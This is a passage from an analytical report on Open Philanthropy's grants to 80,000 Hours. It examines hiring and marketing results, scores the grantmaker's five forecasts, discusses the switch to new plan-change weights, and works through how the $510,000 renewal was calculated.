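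### The spending plan and its results

Open Philanthropy expected the first grant to pay for four junior staff: a researcher to improve the career guide, a career coach, a software engineer to replace a part-time one who was leaving, and a fourth person for research, coaching or marketing. 80,000 Hours could instead hire a smaller number of senior people.

| Item | Plan | Result reported by 80,000 Hours |
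|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four junior hires, or fewer senior ones | Three full-time hires and one departure |
| Salaries | Up about 30 percent | Raised in early 2017, by an unpublished percentage |
| Marketing, first year | $125,000 | $19,572 by the end of November |
| Marketing, second year | About $375,000, if first-year results were favourable | None reported |
| Reserves | A substantial fraction of the grant held for the second year | About $1.35 million in net assets expected at year end, or 15 months' spending |

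The three hires were Brenton Mayer, a doctor who became a coach; Peter Hartree, a former lead engineer who returned nearly full-time; and Niel Bowerman, who specialised in AI policy. Jesse Avshalomov, the head of growth, left because the job did not suit his skills and interests.

Not all three can be attributed to the grant. 80,000 Hours reported in its December 2016 review that Mayer had already accepted his offer. In the financial part of its next review, it explained that it had spent less than planned on salaries mainly because it hired only one full-time person, towards the end of the year, and about one full-time equivalent in freelancers. It had budgeted for four people from the summer. Freelancers did some of the writing and editing that a new researcher might have done.

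Management capacity, as well as money, limited hiring. At the end of 2016, Todd already had as many people as he could easily manage, and 80,000 Hours planned to wait about six months before recruiting again. A year later it was still training other staff to manage.

The salary increase seems to have helped with recruitment. In 2017, 80,000 Hours discussed full-time jobs in detail with five people, and four of them were worried about pay until they heard about the increase. By December it wanted to raise salaries by another 20 to 30 percent, because they did not easily cover the cost of living near a central office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

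Marketing fell furthest short of the plan. 80,000 Hours had intended to advertise workshops and give away books, but it stopped running workshops and did not give away books. Its main experiment was an $11,000 trial of Facebook adverts aimed at students and graduates in their twenties from top universities. After six months, the trial had brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers at roughly $3 each. It had also led to 13 coaching applications and three plan changes scored as 1, and staff had flagged eight people as potential 10s.

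80,000 Hours guessed that the subscribers would yield between 0.1 and 2 points per hundred within two years. At that rate, the adverts would cost $200 to $3,000 per point, or $400 to $6,000 per point in total if adverts made up half of the cost. 80,000 Hours was already paying less than $500 per point, so even the best case was only a slight improvement. It decided not to expand the trial, though it remained interested in adverts for narrower audiences.

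This was probably not the favourable result Open Philanthropy required before releasing the second-year marketing money. 80,000 Hours' provisional budget for 2018 allowed only $27,000 for marketing, or $52,000 if it expanded. But Open Philanthropy did not mention the $375,000 in its renewal write-up, and 80,000 Hours did not account for it in its reviews of 2017 or 2018. No public record shows whether Open Philanthropy withheld the money or let 80,000 Hours use it for something else.

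80,000 Hours expected to have spent $767,347 by the end of 2017, closer to its baseline budget of $688,457 than to the $1,101,469 it had budgeted for rapid expansion. It thought the option to expand had been useful even though it did not use all of the money. It acknowledged that the surplus could do more good in other projects, and lowered its target for reserves from 12 months' spending to seven. The surplus would reduce the amount it needed to raise next.

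### The five forecasts

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, the purpose was to make the predictions behind its decisions explicit and later check their accuracy. On 16 December 2016, it made five forecasts for the first grant to 80,000 Hours and called them rougher than usual.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
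|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours claims at least 1,500 points in 2017 | 66% | No on the old weights; yes on the new |
| It claims at least 2,400 points in 2017 | 33% | No on the old weights; unclear on the new |
| It hires at least two staff in 2017 | 60% | Yes |
| It raises at least $750,000 from other donors by 1 February 2017 | 70% | Yes, about $1 million |
| It raises at least $1.25 million from other donors by 1 February 2017 | 35% | No, about $1 million |

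The fundraising forecasts were good. Linear interpolation between the two probabilities gives a median of about $1.04 million, very close to the result. Open Philanthropy had some help from a late-2016 appeal in which 80,000 Hours said it expected about £900,000 (roughly $1.1 million) from existing donors. Open Philanthropy already knew the result when it published the forecasts, but it gave the date on which it had made them.

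The hiring forecast came true by a small margin. Mayer had probably accepted his job before Open Philanthropy made the forecast, but Hartree and Bowerman were enough to meet the threshold without him.

Open Philanthropy's expectations for plan changes were close to those of 80,000 Hours. The same straight-line method gives an even chance of about 1,940 points, while 80,000 Hours was aiming for 2,000, a target it called "achievable but aggressive". It had mentioned over 3,000 in its appeal a few weeks earlier.

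### The change of metric

80,000 Hours recorded 728 plan changes scored as 0.1, 632 scored as 1 and 50 scored as 10 in the year to November 2017. On the weights in use when Open Philanthropy made its forecasts, the total was:

0.1 × 728 + 1 × 632 + 10 × 50 = 1,204.8

This was 31 percent more than in 2016, but well short of 1,500. In June, 80,000 Hours had dropped its target for total points and begun to focus on plan changes scored as 10. It aimed for 40 of these and recorded 50, up from 19 the year before.

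In its review of the year, 80,000 Hours also recalculated its figures using new categories of 100 and 1000. This brought the 2017 total to roughly 2,400, twice the 2016 total calculated the same way.

All of the extra points came from four people, three rated 100 and one rated 1000. They were probably people already in the records whose ratings had risen, because the new categories increased the year's count from 1,410 plan changes to 1,414 and left the number of 10s at 50. When a rating rises, 80,000 Hours adds only the difference, so a move from 100 to 1000 is worth 900 points. If the other three people had moved up from 10 to 100, the total was:

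1,204.8 + 900 + 3 × 90 = 2,374.8

If those three were new cases, the total was 2,404.8. Whether the second forecast came true therefore depends on how 80,000 Hours had previously scored the three people, which it did not publish. But its next annual review listed only two plan changes rated 100 for 2017, which would probably put the total below 2,400 either way.

80,000 Hours said it had become more confident that plan changes in the old top category differed in value by a factor of at least 100. It based this on its own evaluation and a survey of about 30 leaders in the effective altruism community. It valued plan changes in "donor dollars", meaning the extra donations to effective altruism causes that would do as much good. Its average estimates were $7,000 for a plan change rated 1, $100,000 for one rated 10 and $1.6 million for one rated 100.

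80,000 Hours valued the single plan change rated 1000 at $20 million, with a range from $700,000 to $60 million. It had first recorded this person in 2016 and thought it would have valued the change at about $3 million then. Three-quarters of the extra points therefore came from rating one person's career more highly.

The new categories were a reasonable way to record such large differences, but the old weights are a fairer test of the forecasts because Open Philanthropy had only that scale in mind when it made them. Spending per point rose from about $440 in 2016 to $637 in 2017 on the old weights, while 80,000 Hours reported no increase on the new ones.

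The new total was also volatile. 80,000 Hours recorded ten plan changes rated 100 in 2018, far more than the year before, but it missed its target of 2,200 points by 487. Its points did not grow mainly because it had not found another plan change rated 1000.

*80,000 Hours annual review released* (Todd, 2017) presented the results on a forum for effective altruists. A reader then raised a different doubt. Some of the most valuable plan changes had led to jobs at effective altruism organisations, and the reader pointed out that these organisations recruited competitively and would otherwise have hired someone else. The benefit of such a plan change might then be only how much better the person hired was than the next best candidate.

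80,000 Hours replied that it tried to subtract what the person would have done otherwise and the influence that other groups might have had. It thought the best jobs did so much more good than most others that the person's alternative usually reduced the estimate by only 10 to 50 percent. It also argued that effective altruism organisations were short of talent, and cited its survey, in which those organisations put a high value on additional staff even after allowing for replacements.

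The reader was not persuaded, and had the impression that these organisations usually had several good candidates. Only the survey addressed this objection, since the other points were about what the new employee would otherwise have done, rather than whom the employer would otherwise have hired. In the survey, organisations estimated what they would pay to keep people they had already chosen, which is weak evidence about the candidates they had turned down.

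### Scoring the forecasts

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. On the old weights, Open Philanthropy's score for the first grant is:

(0.66² + 0.33² + 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.35²) ÷ 5 = 0.18

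With the new weights, the score is 0.12 if 80,000 Hours fell just short of 2,400 points and 0.19 if it reached 2,400. The second score is worse because Open Philanthropy had thought 80,000 Hours was unlikely to reach 2,400.

All three scores are better than Open Philanthropy's later average. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022) reports a mean score of 0.217 across 743 of the organization's forecasts. But the difference could easily be luck, because the expected score would have been about 0.22 even if all five probabilities had been exactly right.

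Five forecasts are too few to show whether Open Philanthropy was well calibrated, meaning that events it considered 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts at similar probabilities, and Open Philanthropy made only one or two at each level. The forecasts were also not independent, because two concerned the same points total and two the same fundraising total.

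Prieto grouped forecasts into bands of ten percentage points and calculated a range for how often events in each band really happen. All but one band contained at least 40 forecasts. Applying the same method to the two forecasts of 33 and 35 percent, both of which failed on the old weights, gives a 90 percent range of about 2 to 63 percent, so the forecaster could have been far too confident, far too cautious or exactly right.

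Prieto also warned that the person who made a forecast usually scored it, and might unconsciously settle an ambiguous case in their own favour. The points forecasts were ambiguous, and Open Philanthropy did not publish its scores for them, so it is not known which weights it used.

### How the renewal came to $510,000

Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it expected to recommend another grant at the beginning of 2018. The amount would be the smallest of:

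- $1.25 million
- the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- the amount it needed to have $3.75 million in its bank account.

80,000 Hours expected to have $1,373,261 in cash at the end of 2017, so it would have needed about $2.4 million to reach $3.75 million, well above the $1.25 million cap. Open Philanthropy reported that the amount raised from other donors was smaller than both the shortfall and the cap, and that it had used this amount to set the grant at $510,000. The grant was about a third below the bottom of the $750,000 to $1.25 million range Open Philanthropy had expected.

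The rule worked like a matching offer, in which each additional dollar from another donor would bring in a dollar from Open Philanthropy until 80,000 Hours reached the cap. This gave 80,000 Hours a strong reason to find other donors, and those donors a reason to contribute. It also prevented Open Philanthropy from giving more than everyone else combined in the renewal.

The limit on the bank balance could have had the opposite effect. If 80,000 Hours had held more than $2.5 million, saving or raising another dollar could have reduced its grant by a dollar. Its balance was too far below that level for this to matter.

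None of the three amounts depended directly on plan changes, hiring or marketing results. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask about all of these, but it did not report any answers in the renewal write-up. A poor year would have reduced the grant only if it had discouraged other donors, a handful of whom provided most of 80,000 Hours' money. The first grant may have made the second smaller. 80,000 Hours had met its target by March, so it did not need to raise money for the rest of 2017 and had less for Open Philanthropy to match.

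The smaller award does not seem to have held 80,000 Hours back. It spent $1.4 million in 2018, about as much as it had budgeted for expansion.

However, the published figures do not explain why the amount from other donors was $510,000. 80,000 Hours reported income of $1,989,462 for 2017. Subtracting the whole of Open Philanthropy's first grant leaves:

$1,989,462 − $1,125,000 = $864,462

A renewal of that size would have been within the expected range. The conditional marketing money does not explain the difference. If Open Philanthropy held back $375,000 in 2017, other donors must have provided even more of the income, and the rule would have produced a grant of about $1.24 million.

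The award was exactly half of $1.02 million, the target 80,000 Hours set for its next fundraising round in December 2017. 80,000 Hours expected Open Philanthropy to cover 33 to 50 percent of this target and was looking for other donors to match it. Judging by these figures, Open Philanthropy may have counted only what others gave or promised in the new round, but this fits the wording of the rule only if the other donors had committed their half by the end of December.

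80,000 Hours had raised about $1 million from other donors in the year to 1 February 2017, but its income for the whole of 2016 was only $388,020, so at least $600,000 must have arrived in January 2017 or still have been pledges at that point. One possible reason to leave out earlier donations is that Open Philanthropy considered this money part of the previous round, which its first grant had helped to complete.

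In its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours did not explain the $510,000. It did propose collecting only part of donors' pledges if its reserves would otherwise exceed 30 months' spending, and said it had done "something similar in 2017". That could have lowered the figure, because Open Philanthropy would have had less to match if 80,000 Hours had declined other donors' pledges that year. 80,000 Hours did not say how much it had declined, or from whom.
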